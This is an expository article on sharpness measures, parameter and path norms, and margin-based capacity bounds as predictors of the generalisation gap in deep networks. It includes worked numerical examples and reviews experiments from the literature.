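# Parameter norms and loss perturbation as measures of sharpness for predicting generalisation in deep networks

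## Sharpness, parameter norms and the generalisation gap

Researchers compute sharpness and weight norms from a trained neural network to predict how well it will perform on data outside its training set. A neural network is a layered function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the correct answers on the training examples. A modern network often has more weights than training examples. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that an architecture that generalises well from correct labels can also reach zero training error on random ones. A network with a low training loss can therefore perform well or badly on new data, and predicting which requires some other property of its weights.

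Sharpness measures how much perturbing the weights raises the training loss. A parameter norm measures the size of the weights and requires no perturbation. The literature contains many versions of each, along with hybrids that correct sharpness for the size of the weights. The term "norm-based sharpness" does not refer to any single one of these measures.

### The generalisation gap and rank correlation

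The generalisation gap is the amount by which a network does worse on new data than on its training data:

gap = test loss − training loss

The first term is the expected loss over the distribution the data come from, but researchers estimate it on a held-out test set, and they differ over which loss to use. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks and defined the gap as a difference in error rates. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, subtract training loss from test loss. The loss gap can change while the error gap stays the same. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so doubling every score changes none of its errors but changes the usual cross-entropy loss, which depends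 on how far apart the scores are.

Both studies compare only networks that have reached a low training loss, because a small gap alone does not mean that a network performs well. A network that guesses at random does equally badly on the training and test sets, so its gap is about zero.

To test a measure, a researcher trains many networks, ranks them by the measure and by the gap, and compares the two orders. The usual statistic is Kendall's tau. For M networks with measure values s and gaps g,

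τ = 2 / (M(M − 1)) × the sum over all pairs i < j of sign(sᵢ − sⱼ) × sign(gᵢ − gⱼ)

Each pair contributes +1 if the network with the higher value also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller one. The factor in front divides by the number of pairs. Four networks make six pairs, so if the orders agree on five of them, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means the measure orders three out of four pairs correctly. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) uses the same coefficient with test error in place of the gap.

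### Sharpness and curvature

Training usually ends near a minimum, a point in weight space from which small moves do not lower the loss. The idea that wide minima generalise better than narrow ones goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* and the journal article that followed, *Flat Minima* (1997). They called a minimum flat if it lies in a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Their argument rests on minimum description length, the principle that the best model is the one that allows the shortest description of the data. In a flat region, one can round the weights to a few digits without spoiling the fit, whereas a sharp minimum needs many digits. Flat minima therefore correspond to simple networks, which should overfit less.

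Later researchers mostly replaced the size of the region with the rise in loss at a given distance. Write L(w) for the training loss at weights w and δ for a perturbation. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise within a distance ρ:

worst-case sharpness = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

Expected sharpness is the average rise under random noise, usually normal noise with standard deviation σ on every weight:

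expected sharpness = average over δ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

For small perturbations, both measures reduce to curvature. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum the slope is zero, so a perturbation δ raises the loss by approximately ½ δᵀHδ. The worst perturbation of length ρ points in the direction in which the loss curves most. It raises the loss by about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in that direction. Under random noise, the cross terms average out because the noise on each weight is independent, so the average rise is about ½σ² times the trace of H. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of H and measures the total curvature over all directions.

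Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that when a network has not quite reached a minimum, the slope dominates worst-case sharpness at small radii but still averages out of expected sharpness, so the two can measure different things. The full Hessian of a large network is too big to store, so Cheng and colleagues estimate its trace from random vectors (Hutchinson's method) and its largest eigenvalue by Lanczos iteration, neither of which needs the whole matrix. The curvature approximation becomes inaccurate at larger radii, so any perturbation-based measure has to specify its radius.

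### Large batches and sharp minima

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) made sharpness a prominent candidate predictor of generalisation. Each training step estimates the slope of the loss from a batch of examples. Larger batches make it easier to spread the work over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that they produced worse networks. To study this problem, Keskar and colleagues trained six networks, two fully connected and four convolutional, on image and speech data. They trained each network five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of a tenth of the training set.

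Training accuracy was above 98% in every case. Test accuracy was lower with large batches for all six networks. It fell from 98.03% to 97.81% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and from 63.08% to 57.81% for a deep convolutional network on the CIFAR-100 images. The paper uses "generalization gap" to mean this drop in test accuracy from small to large batches, not the difference between test and training performance.

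For sharpness they searched a box around the trained weights for the highest loss and reported

100 × (highest loss in the box − L(w)) / (1 + L(w))

where the box allows each weight wᵢ to move by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1). With ε at 0.001, the deep network on CIFAR-10 scored 8.68 after small-batch training and 925.32 after large-batch training. Across the six networks the large-batch value was between about 9 and 220 times the small-batch one. The loss did not rise on all sides of these sharp minima. It climbed steeply within a small subspace, perhaps 5% of the dimensions, and stayed fairly level in most others.

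That is a large and consistent difference, but only one training setting varied. Jiang and colleagues warn that in such a design, the setting may change both the measure and the test accuracy even if the measure has no effect on generalisation. One of Keskar and colleagues' follow-ups also fits poorly with a simple account in which sharpness causes the loss of accuracy. Data augmentation and adversarial training recovered some of the lost accuracy, yet large-batch training still ended at relatively sharp minima.

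### Norms and margins

The plainest measure of weight size is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights:

‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

It is the length of the list of weights taken as a single vector. Weight decay, a common training technique, penalises its square.

Two other norms follow the way in which layers multiply one another. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and the spectral norm product multiplies these factors over all L layers:

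spectral norm product = ‖W₁‖₂ × ‖W₂‖₂ × … × ‖W_L‖₂

Most networks in this literature use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. A ReLU never enlarges a difference between two inputs, so the product is an upper limit on how much the network can magnify a change in its input. The true magnification may be far smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most.

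The path norm works route by route. It takes every route from an input to an output, multiplies the weights along it, and combines the products:

path norm = √(the sum over all routes of (the product of the weights on the route)²)

A network with one input, two hidden units and one output has two routes from input to output. If the incoming weights are 1 and 2 and the outgoing weights are 3 and 1, the products of the weights along these routes are 3 and 2, and the path norm is √(3² + 2²) = √13, or about 3.6. A deep network has too many routes to list, but squaring every weight and passing an input of ones through the network gives the sum of the squared products in one forward pass. Neyshabur and colleagues also use a version that sums absolute products instead of squares.

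None of these norms is enough for a classifier. Dividing all the weights by the same number shrinks every score together and leaves the chosen class as it was, so a network can have a tiny norm and the same errors. There is a worse problem with cross-entropy loss, which approaches zero only as the scores grow without limit. Once a network makes no training errors, Neyshabur and colleagues observe, its norm mostly reflects how long training was allowed to continue. Their remedy is to set the norm against the margin, the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

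margin(x) = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class

A positive margin means the network classified the example correctly, and a larger one means the correct class's score leads by more. The smallest margin in a training set would depend on a single odd example, so researchers use a low percentile instead. Neyshabur and colleagues used the fifth in their experiments, and Jiang and colleagues used the tenth. Dividing a norm by a suitable power of the margin cancels the overall scale of the scores. Capacity bounds motivate these ratios and are part of the case for norms.

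### Rescaling in a network with two weights

The weights have another freedom besides overall scale. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the function the network computes. A network with two weights is enough to show how this rescaling affects sharpness.

Let the output be abx, where x is the input and a and b are positive weights. For positive x, a single ReLU unit between a and b would make no difference. The training set is one example, x = 1 with target 1, and the loss is half the squared error:

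L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, so the minima form a curve. On this curve the mixed second derivative, 2ab − 1, equals 1, and the Hessian has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²). Its trace is a² + b² and its determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace. The trace and the largest eigenvalue, both common measures of curvature, are therefore both a² + b².

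| Quantity | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Expected sharpness at σ = 0.1 | 0.01005 | 0.5001 |
| Squared parameter norm | 2 | 100.01 |
| Spectral norm product | 1 | 1 |
| Path norm | 1 | 1 |

The two columns describe the same function, so they have the same training loss, the same test loss on any data and the same generalisation gap, but their curvature differs by a factor of 50. This is because a multiplies any change in b. Adding 0.1 to b changes the output from 1 to 1.1 in the left column and from 1 to 2 in the right.

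The parameter norm fails in the same way as sharpness, because its square is also a² + b² and so takes the same two values. The path norm does not change, because the factors of 10 and 0.1 lie on the same path and cancel. The general reason, given by Neyshabur and colleagues, is that a path norm equals the smallest value that a certain product of layer norms can take over all rescalings of the network. The product of spectral norms is also unchanged here, but in a wider network it is generally invariant only to rescaling a whole layer, whereas the path norm is also invariant to rescaling any single unit.

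### What Dinh and colleagues proved

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used the freedom to rescale a ReLU network's layers without changing its function to argue against the usual definitions of flatness. In a network with one hidden layer, multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's block by α². At any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, a suitable α therefore makes its largest eigenvalue and trace arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can enlarge many eigenvalues at once, so counting the large eigenvalues is also an unreliable measure of sharpness.

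Worst-case sharpness within a fixed radius fails for a different reason. One can shrink the first layer until its weights lie within that radius of zero, and enlarge the second to compensate. The search region then contains a network whose first layer is zero and whose output is constant. In the two-weight example, a = 0.01 and b = 100 fit perfectly, but reducing a by 0.01 to zero raises the loss to ½. The original notion of flatness as a large region of low error also fails, because for these networks the region around every minimum has infinite volume, so all minima are equally flat.

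The same paper considers arbitrary changes of coordinates. The weights are only one choice of coordinates for a family of functions, and changing coordinates can make a chosen minimum flatter or sharper relative to the others. Description length has the same problem, because the number of digits a weight needs depends on its units.

Raw sharpness is therefore a property of a particular set of weights, not of the function they compute. A sharper minimum does not always have a larger generalisation gap, because every such minimum of a ReLU network has an arbitrarily sharp twin that generalises equally well. Dinh and colleagues constructed these twins by hand from existing minima, so their proof does not establish which twin training will find. In the two-weight network, rescaling can raise a² + b² without limit but cannot lower it below 2, the value at a = b = 1. Weight decay pulls the weights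 towards that balanced point, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that such balancing may explain why the parameter norm works well in some of their experiments despite its dependence on scale. The lower limit disappears under weight normalisation, which divides each weight vector by its length, and rescaling can then make every minimum as flat or as sharp as one likes.

Some evidence suggests that differences in flatness remain after correcting for scale. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained two copies of one network on photographs of house numbers, one in the ordinary way and one with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on further examples. Both classified every training image correctly, but the ordinary copy reached 97.1% test accuracy and the other only 28.2%. The less accurate copy was also visibly sharper in plots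 made after rescaling each convolutional filter to length one. Because the contrast is extreme by design, it gives little indication of whether flatness can rank networks that were all trained in the ordinary way.

### Three meanings of "norm-based"

Researchers have brought weight size into the prediction of generalisation in three ways, and the word "norm-based" could describe any of them.

One approach to predicting generalisation uses a norm of the weights, such as the path norm, the product of spectral norms or the parameter norm, with or without a margin. It doesn't require perturbing the weights or differentiating the loss. Whether the measure stays the same when the weights are rescaled depends on the norm.

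Another is to keep the Hessian and multiply curvature by squared weights. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies a Hessian measure by the squared norm of the weights. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, use a finer version for one chosen layer. If wᵢ is the list of weights into unit i of that layer, and Hᵢⱼ the block of second derivatives that pairs the weights into unit i with those into unit j, then

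relative flatness = the sum over i and j of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ × trace(Hᵢⱼ)

where ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is the inner product of the two lists. Despite the name, a higher value means a sharper minimum. Doubling the layer's weights, with a compensating change elsewhere, quadruples the inner products and quarters the curvature, so the sum stays put. For the weight b in the example it is b² × a² = 1 in both columns. The protection is not quite complete: rescaling the individual units that feed the chosen layer can still alter the value unless one standardises their outputs first. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) extends relative flatness to convolutional layers. Cheng and colleagues apply the same principle to all the weights at once, multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the absolute values of the two weights concerned. In the example this gives a matrix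 of ones, with trace 2 and largest eigenvalue 2, whichever column one starts from.

The remaining approach is to scale the perturbation to the weights, so that large weights may move further than small ones. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) does this with a measure called adaptive sharpness. It uses the weight pairs (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) as an illustration. A search region of fixed shape gives the two pairs different sharpness values, while a region stretched in proportion to the weights gives them the same value. In the two-weight network, raising b by 10% takes the output to 1.1 and the loss to 0.005 in both columns. Kwon and colleagues count Keskar and colleagues' box as a special case, but its "+1" means that the allowed movement is not proportional to the weight. A weight of 1 may move by 2ε, and a weight of 0.1 may move by 1.1ε rather than 0.2ε. With ε at 0.001, the box measure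 is about nine times higher at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), compared with a factor of 50 for raw curvature. This supports the view of Andriushchenko and colleagues that the box reduces the rescaling problem without removing it.

Scaled curvature and scaled perturbation are close relatives. If the noise on each weight has standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|, Andriushchenko and colleagues show, the expected rise in loss for small ρ is

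½ρ² × the sum over all weights of wᵢ² × Hᵢᵢ

where Hᵢᵢ is now the curvature along a single weight. This is half ρ² times the trace of the rescaled Hessian that Cheng and colleagues use. The agreement holds only while the perturbation is small, and relative flatness stands somewhat apart even then, because it covers one layer and includes products between the weights of different units.

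## The case for parameter norms

Researchers who favour norms as predictors of generalisation argue from capacity, which is roughly the largest number of randomly labelled examples that a class of networks can fit. Random labels contain no pattern that carries over to new data, so a class with a large capacity can reach a low training error without learning anything useful. If a class can fit only 1,000 random labels but a network in it fits 50,000 real ones, the real labels must contain a pattern, and the network will probably do well on new data from the same source.

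An unrestricted architecture has too much capacity for this argument. A standard measure of capacity, the VC dimension, grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers, and many networks have more weights than training examples. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore consider only those networks in an architecture for which some measure lies below a chosen value. They want a low value of this measure to guarantee a small generalisation gap, and they want training to produce networks with low values. Theorems establish the guarantee for several norms, but experiments must test whether training produces low values.

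### How a norm limits the fit to random labels

The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear predictor, which computes a single score w · x and uses its sign as the class. Let the labels yᵢ be +1 or −1, so that the margin on an example is yᵢ(w · xᵢ). Suppose the inputs have length at most R, the weight vector has length at most B, and the predictor fits m random labels with a margin of at least γ on each. Averaging the margins gives

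γ ≤ (1/m) × w · (y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ) ≤ (B/m) × ‖y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ‖

Because the labels are random signs, the vectors in the sum partly cancel, and its length is typically no more than about R√m. It follows that γ is at most about BR/√m, or

m ≤ (BR/γ)²

With inputs of length 1, a weight norm of 10 and a margin of 1, the predictor can fit only about 100 random labels, whether it has a thousand weights or a million. It can fit more real labels than this if they follow a pattern, because the vectors yᵢxᵢ can then point in similar directions and their sum can have a length close to Rm.

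Statisticians express the same idea through Rademacher complexity. For each random draw of signs, they take the highest correlation that any function in the class can achieve with those signs, and Rademacher complexity is the average of this value over the draws. If it is low, the class has a small worst-case gap. For neural networks, the proofs replace B with a quantity that combines the weights of all the layers.

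Low sharpness alone does not limit a network's capacity. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies every score by c to the power L. If a network has fitted a set of random labels, increasing c leaves its predictions unchanged, but a perturbation of fixed length ρ becomes tiny compared with the weights. As c grows, every network within that distance classifies all the training examples correctly by a growing margin and its cross-entropy loss approaches zero, so worst-case sharpness at that radius also tends to zero. Any labels the architecture can fit can therefore be fitted with sharpness below any given level. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude from this dependence on scale that sharpness alone cannot control capacity, though it can do so together with a norm in a PAC-Bayes bound.

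Norms are also simpler to compute, because they don't require choosing a radius or searching for the worst perturbation. Neyshabur and colleagues used 2,000 steps of gradient ascent for that search. Dividing by the margin requires one choice, the percentile at which to read the margin, but they found that percentiles between 0.1 and 10 gave almost the same qualitative results.

### Four measures divided by the margin

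Neyshabur and colleagues study four norm-based measures, each taken from a capacity bound. Let W₁ to W_L be the weight matrices of a network with L layers, hᵢ the number of units in layer i, and γ the margin. Leaving out terms that depend only on the inputs, the bounds are proportional to

ℓ₂ measure = (1/γ²) × the product over layers of 4‖Wᵢ‖_F²

ℓ₁ path measure = (1/γ²) × (the sum over routes of the product of 2|w| along the route)²

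ℓ₂ path measure = (1/γ²) × the sum over routes of the product of 4hᵢw² along the route

spectral measure = (1/γ²) × the product over layers of hᵢ‖Wᵢ‖₂²

Here w is the weight that a route uses in layer i. The Frobenius norm ‖Wᵢ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights, and ‖Wᵢ‖₂ is the spectral norm.

The ℓ₂ measure multiplies the squared Frobenius norms of the layers, whereas the squared parameter norm adds them. A product of L positive numbers is never larger than their average raised to the power L, so the ℓ₂ measure is at most (‖w‖²/L) to the power L, and equals it when all the layers have the same norm. A small parameter norm therefore guarantees a small product, but a small product can occur with a large parameter norm. In the earlier network with weights 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and the squared parameter norm is 100.01.

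The ℓ₂-norm and ℓ₁-path measures bound capacity at any network width, whereas the ℓ₂-path and spectral measures include a factor of hᵢ, the number of units, for each layer. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, worked out which norms can control capacity independently of size. A separate limit on the weights into each unit can do so only if it limits the sum of their absolute values. A limit on a norm of all the weights together can do so only if the power p in that norm is at most 2. Some dependence on width is unavoidable for the ℓ₂-path measure, but Neyshabur and colleagues leave open whether this is also true of the spectral measure.

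All four bounds can also grow exponentially with depth. The factor of 4 per layer in the ℓ₂ measure multiplies to about a million over ten layers. Without further conditions on the weights, some exponential dependence is unavoidable, although 4 may be larger than necessary. These factors cancel when networks with the same architecture are compared, and Neyshabur and colleagues leave them out of their plots. They describe their use of capacity as a "very crude yardstick", suitable for studying trends but not for predicting the size of the generalisation gap.

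Norms also limit how fast a network's output can change with its input, a rate known as the Lipschitz constant, but this limit alone does not explain the capacity bounds. The capacity of the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with the number of input values. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, note that the resulting bound on the gap shrinks only as n^(−1/d), for n training examples and d input values. They used 1,268,355 training images of 150,528 values each from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The factor is then about 0.9999, so the images hardly tighten the bound. Bounds based directly on norms shrink as 1/√n, which here is about 0.0009.

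### Why the norm needs the margin, and the margin needs the norm

Cross-entropy training keeps enlarging the weights even after the network classifies every training example correctly, so a norm that isn't divided by the margin depends on when training stops. With two classes, the loss on an example with margin z is ln(1 + e^(−z)). A margin of 9.21 gives a loss of 0.0001, and a margin of 11.51 gives 0.00001. If every example has a margin of 9.21, a two-layer ReLU network can cut its loss tenfold by multiplying all its weights by 1.118. Its predictions stay the same, but the product of its layers' squared Frobenius norms grows by 56%.

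The squared margin has also grown by 56%, so dividing the norm by it cancels the change. In real training the weights don't just grow in proportion, and different optimisers increase them at different rates. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore call it meaningless to compare the undivided norms of networks trained with different optimisers.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound containing only the margin would be invalid. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 multiplies every margin by 1,000, so such a bound would imply a much smaller test error even though the classifier makes exactly the same mistakes.

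### The spectrally normalised bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound built on the product of spectral norms. They define the spectral complexity of a ReLU network as

R = (‖W₁‖₂ × … × ‖W_L‖₂) × (the sum over layers of (‖Wᵢ − Mᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖₂)^(2/3))^(3/2)

The norm with subscript 2,1 is the sum of the lengths of the weight vectors into each unit of the layer. Mᵢ is a reference matrix fixed before seeing the data. Zero is a simple choice. For a residual network, whose layers add a correction to their input, the identity matrix is more sensible, because R then measures how far each layer is from passing its input through unchanged.

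The theorem covers every network and every margin γ at once. With high probability over the draw of n training examples,

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + a term of order ‖X‖R/(γn) + a small term for chance

up to logarithmic factors, where ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the inputs. If the inputs have similar lengths, ‖X‖ grows as √n, and the middle term shrinks as R/(γ√n). A larger γ makes the middle term smaller but counts more training examples as failures.

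R contains the product of the spectral norms because errors can grow from layer to layer. The proof approximates each weight matrix by one from a finite list and counts the combinations needed to cover the whole class. An approximation error in one layer passes through all the later layers, each of which can magnify it by up to its spectral norm. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks with a spectral norm product of at most r grows at least in proportion to r. Any bound for that class must therefore depend on the product, but this result does not show whether the second factor of R is necessary.

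The numbers of layers and units appear explicitly only in logarithms, but the second factor can also grow with network size. For a square layer of h units, with Mᵢ set to zero, the ratio in the sum can be anything from 1 to h. In a network of ten layers, each with 1,000 units and an orthogonal weight matrix (one that preserves lengths), every ratio is 1,000. The spectral norm product is then 1, and R is about 31,600. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), Neyshabur's thesis, derives a similar bound by a PAC-Bayes argument. According to Bartlett and colleagues, that bound never improves on theirs.

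To see whether R reflects the difficulty of a task, Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. They trained it without regularisation, using both true and random labels, and measured the gap as test error minus training error. The spectral norm product followed the gap closely during training, while the parameter norm did not. The product kept rising after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth. Any two quantities that rise during training will tend to correlate, so the comparison between true and random labels is stronger evidence. The unnormalised margins had similar distributions for both sets of labels, but once divided by spectral complexity, they were clearly smaller for the network trained on random labels.

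The ordering of other datasets by normalised margin was mostly plausible. Networks trained on MNIST had much larger margins than those trained on CIFAR-10. Margins on CIFAR-100 were about as small as those on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100, but a network can learn something useful from CIFAR-100 and nothing useful from random labels, so the measure failed to separate two quite different cases. They also found that weight decay had little effect on the margins, and they had no proof that ordinary training finds networks with large margins.

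### Computing a path norm in one forward pass

*Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) uses an efficient computation of the path norm to build a training method that is unaffected by rescaling the weights. For fully connected ReLU networks without biases, the norm can be computed from a forward pass with squared weights and an input of ones.

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output. The first hidden unit has incoming weights 1 and −2 and outgoing weight 2. The second has incoming weights 3 and 1 and outgoing weight −1. The four routes have these products:

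- first input, first hidden unit: 1 × 2 = 2
- second input, first hidden unit: −2 × 2 = −4
- first input, second hidden unit: 3 × (−1) = −3
- second input, second hidden unit: 1 × (−1) = −1

Their squares add up to 4 + 16 + 9 + 1 = 30, so the path norm is √30, or about 5.48.

In the forward pass, the squared weights into the first hidden unit are 1 and 4, so an input of ones gives it the value 5. The second hidden unit receives 9 + 1 = 10. The squared outgoing weights are 4 and 1, so the output is 5 × 4 + 10 × 1 = 30. The pass gives the right answer because squared weights are never negative, so the ReLUs leave every value unchanged and each unit adds up the contributions of all the paths that reach it. Using absolute values instead of squares gives the ℓ₁ path norm, which is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10.

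Ten hidden layers of 100 units contain 100¹⁰ routes between each input and each output, and one forward pass accounts for all of them.

The same small network also shows how the norms respond to rescaling a single unit by a factor of 10.

| Quantity | Original weights | First hidden unit rescaled by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared path norm | 30 | 30 |
| ℓ₁ path norm | 10 | 10 |
| Product of squared Frobenius norms | 75 | 530.4 |
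| Spectral norm product | 7.14 | 22.81 |

A different product of layer norms shrinks to the path norm under the best rescaling. It multiplies together the length of the longest incoming weight vector in each layer. In the original network, this gives √10 × √5 = √50. Rescaling both hidden units so that their incoming vectors have length 1 changes their outgoing weights to 2√5 and −√10. The vector into the output then has length √30, so the product falls to √30, which is the path norm. Gonon and colleagues give this relation as one reason to prefer the path norm to a product of layer norms. They add that in large-scale tests, path norms rose with the gap while such products fell.

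### Pooling, skip connections and the size of the bounds

The simple recipe does not cover most modern convolutional networks, because they contain pooling units, which output the maximum or average of several values, and skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers. Gonon and colleagues extended the path norm to ReLU networks of any shape, as long as they have no loops. In this extension, a skip connection is an extra link, so a route can use it or go through the layers it bypasses. A bias starts a new route at its own unit. Batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside a network, becomes an ordinary linear layer after training.

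The forward-pass formula can give the wrong value for networks with max-pooling. Suppose two inputs feed a max-pooling unit through weights of 1, and the unit feeds the output through another weight of 1. Each of the two paths has a weight product of 1, so the ℓ₁ path norm is 2, but an input of ones gives max(1, 1) = 1. Gonon and colleagues proved that the formula becomes correct if every max-pooling unit is replaced with a sum for this calculation. The fractions in average pooling count as weights, so the squared version must square them too. When averaging four values, for example, each weight of 1/4 becomes 1/16.

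They used this wider definition to prove a new bound on the expected gap, in this case test loss minus training loss. In simplified form, it is

expected gap ≤ (4B/√n) × K × C × the largest ℓ₁ path norm in the class

where B is the largest absolute input value and K is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the scores, which is √2 for cross-entropy. C grows roughly as the square root of the depth. An earlier bound by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro for networks with a single output had a factor of 2 to the power of the depth, which is 262,144 for 18 layers.

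Even so, the new bound is far too loose to give a useful numerical guarantee. For ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers, 4BC/√n on ImageNet is only 0.088, so the bound would be informative if the ℓ₁ path norm were no more than about 10. For a standard pretrained ResNet18, the norm is 1.3 × 10³⁰. The margins are too small to offset this in the corresponding bound on classification error, since the largest on the training set are about 30. Replacing the path norm with a suitable product of layer norms would not help, because such a product is never smaller than the path norm.

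Much of the excess comes from the number of routes. The ordinary path norm of the same ResNet18, which squares the products before adding them, is only 250. The two norms can differ this much only if the network has at least 10⁵⁵ routes. The ℓ₁ path norm adds the absolute products of every route, as if a single input could activate them all and none of their contributions cancelled. Gonon and colleagues suggest that bounds might be tighter if they were based on the routes that typical inputs activate, or on path norms with higher powers.

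Pruning, which removes small weights and retrains the rest, reduced the ℓ₁ path norm of a ResNet18 from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁷ over 19 rounds. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned network had higher test accuracy than the full network. Networks with much smaller path norms can therefore perform well, but the bound was uninformative even for the smallest of these norms.

A bound that is too large by a constant factor can still put networks in the right order, so these numbers do not rule out the path norm as a predictor. In the same experiments, however, the ordinary path norm of five pretrained residual networks rose from 250 with 18 layers to 8.9 × 10¹⁰ with 152, although larger networks often generalise better. Part of this rise may come from the pretrained weights, since the networks with 50 or more layers used a different version. The ℓ₁ path norm showed no clear trend when Gonon and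 colleagues varied the amount of training data.

In later work, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, used the list of route products to limit how much a network's output can change when its weights change. If no weight changes sign, the total change in the outputs is at most

max(1, the largest absolute input value) × the sum over routes of the absolute change in the route's product

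In the four-route example, deleting the weight −2 removes one route with product −4. With inputs between −1 and 1, the output can change by at most 4, and it changes by 4 when the inputs are 0 and −1. When pruning only removes weights, the sum over routes is the difference between the ℓ₁ path norms before and after pruning, which takes two forward passes to compute. Gonon and colleagues timed their path-norm routine at 15 milliseconds for ResNet18 on a data-centre graphics processor. The generalisation bounds that follow directly from this result are looser than the path-norm bound of 2023, and neither version covers attention, which transformers rely on.

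Other researchers have begun to use the same list of products for different purposes. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) applies it to PAC-Bayes bounds, and *Path-conditioned training* (2026) uses it to choose which of a network's rescaled versions to train.

### Three experiments with norms and sharpness

Neyshabur and colleagues tested their four measures on networks that had reached zero training error, so that test error equalled the generalisation gap. Two of the three experiments used a modified VGG network with eight convolutional layers. They trained without weight decay and, wherever zero training error was possible, continued until the cross-entropy loss fell below 0.0001. Before computing the norms, they converted each network that used batch normalisation into an equivalent one without it.

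The first experiment compared true and random labels on subsets of CIFAR-10. According to the capacity argument, the capacity needed to fit random labels should grow almost in proportion to the training set, because each new label must be memorised separately. With true labels, a network that has found the pattern should need little extra capacity as the set grows. All four measures were higher for random labels at every size, and the difference widened with more data. The contrast in growth was clearest in the ℓ₂ and ℓ₂ path measures.

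Sharpness did worse. Neyshabur and colleagues used Keskar and colleagues' box measure, letting each weight wᵢ move by up to 0.0005(|wᵢ| + 1). With larger training sets, networks trained on random labels were sharper than those trained on true labels, as expected, but with smaller training sets they were less sharp. The paper's text refers to smaller networks here, although the experiment varied the size of the training set. Separating true from random labels is also an easy test, since it compares networks that have learnt something with networks that cannot do better than guessing on new data.

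The second experiment produced a more gradual range of test errors. Every network trained on the same 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, plus a varying number of further images with random labels, called the "confusion set". All the networks classified the correctly labelled images without error, but test error and the norm-based measures both rose as the confusion set grew. Sharpness predicted test error poorly, and a joint measure of expected sharpness and norm did better.

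This result supports the capacity argument quite directly, because fitting more random labels required larger norms relative to the margin. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the networks with higher test error had also fitted more examples, and the extra examples were deliberately given random labels. A measure that tracks the number of memorised labels would pass this test even if it could not distinguish two networks trained on the same clean data with different learning rates.

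In the third experiment, all the labels were correct and only the width of the network changed. Neyshabur and colleagues trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on MNIST. Thirty-two hidden units were enough to fit the training set, but test error kept falling as they added more. They used no explicit regularisation, so they attributed the improvement to an implicit bias in the training algorithm towards simpler solutions. A good measure should therefore have fallen along with test error.

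All the measures fell as the network grew to 128 hidden units. Beyond that, the ℓ₂ measure and the ℓ₁ path measure rose while test error kept improving. The ℓ₂ path measure seemed to fall with test error, but only because the plot left out the factor for the number of hidden units. Going from 128 to 1,024 units multiplies that factor by eight, so the sum over paths would have to fall more than eightfold for the full measure to decrease. With the factor included, neither the ℓ₂ path measure nor the spectral measure could explain the improvement. Even without it, the spectral measure rose somewhat beyond 512 units. The joint measure of sharpness and norm also stopped explaining the improvement at about 128 units.

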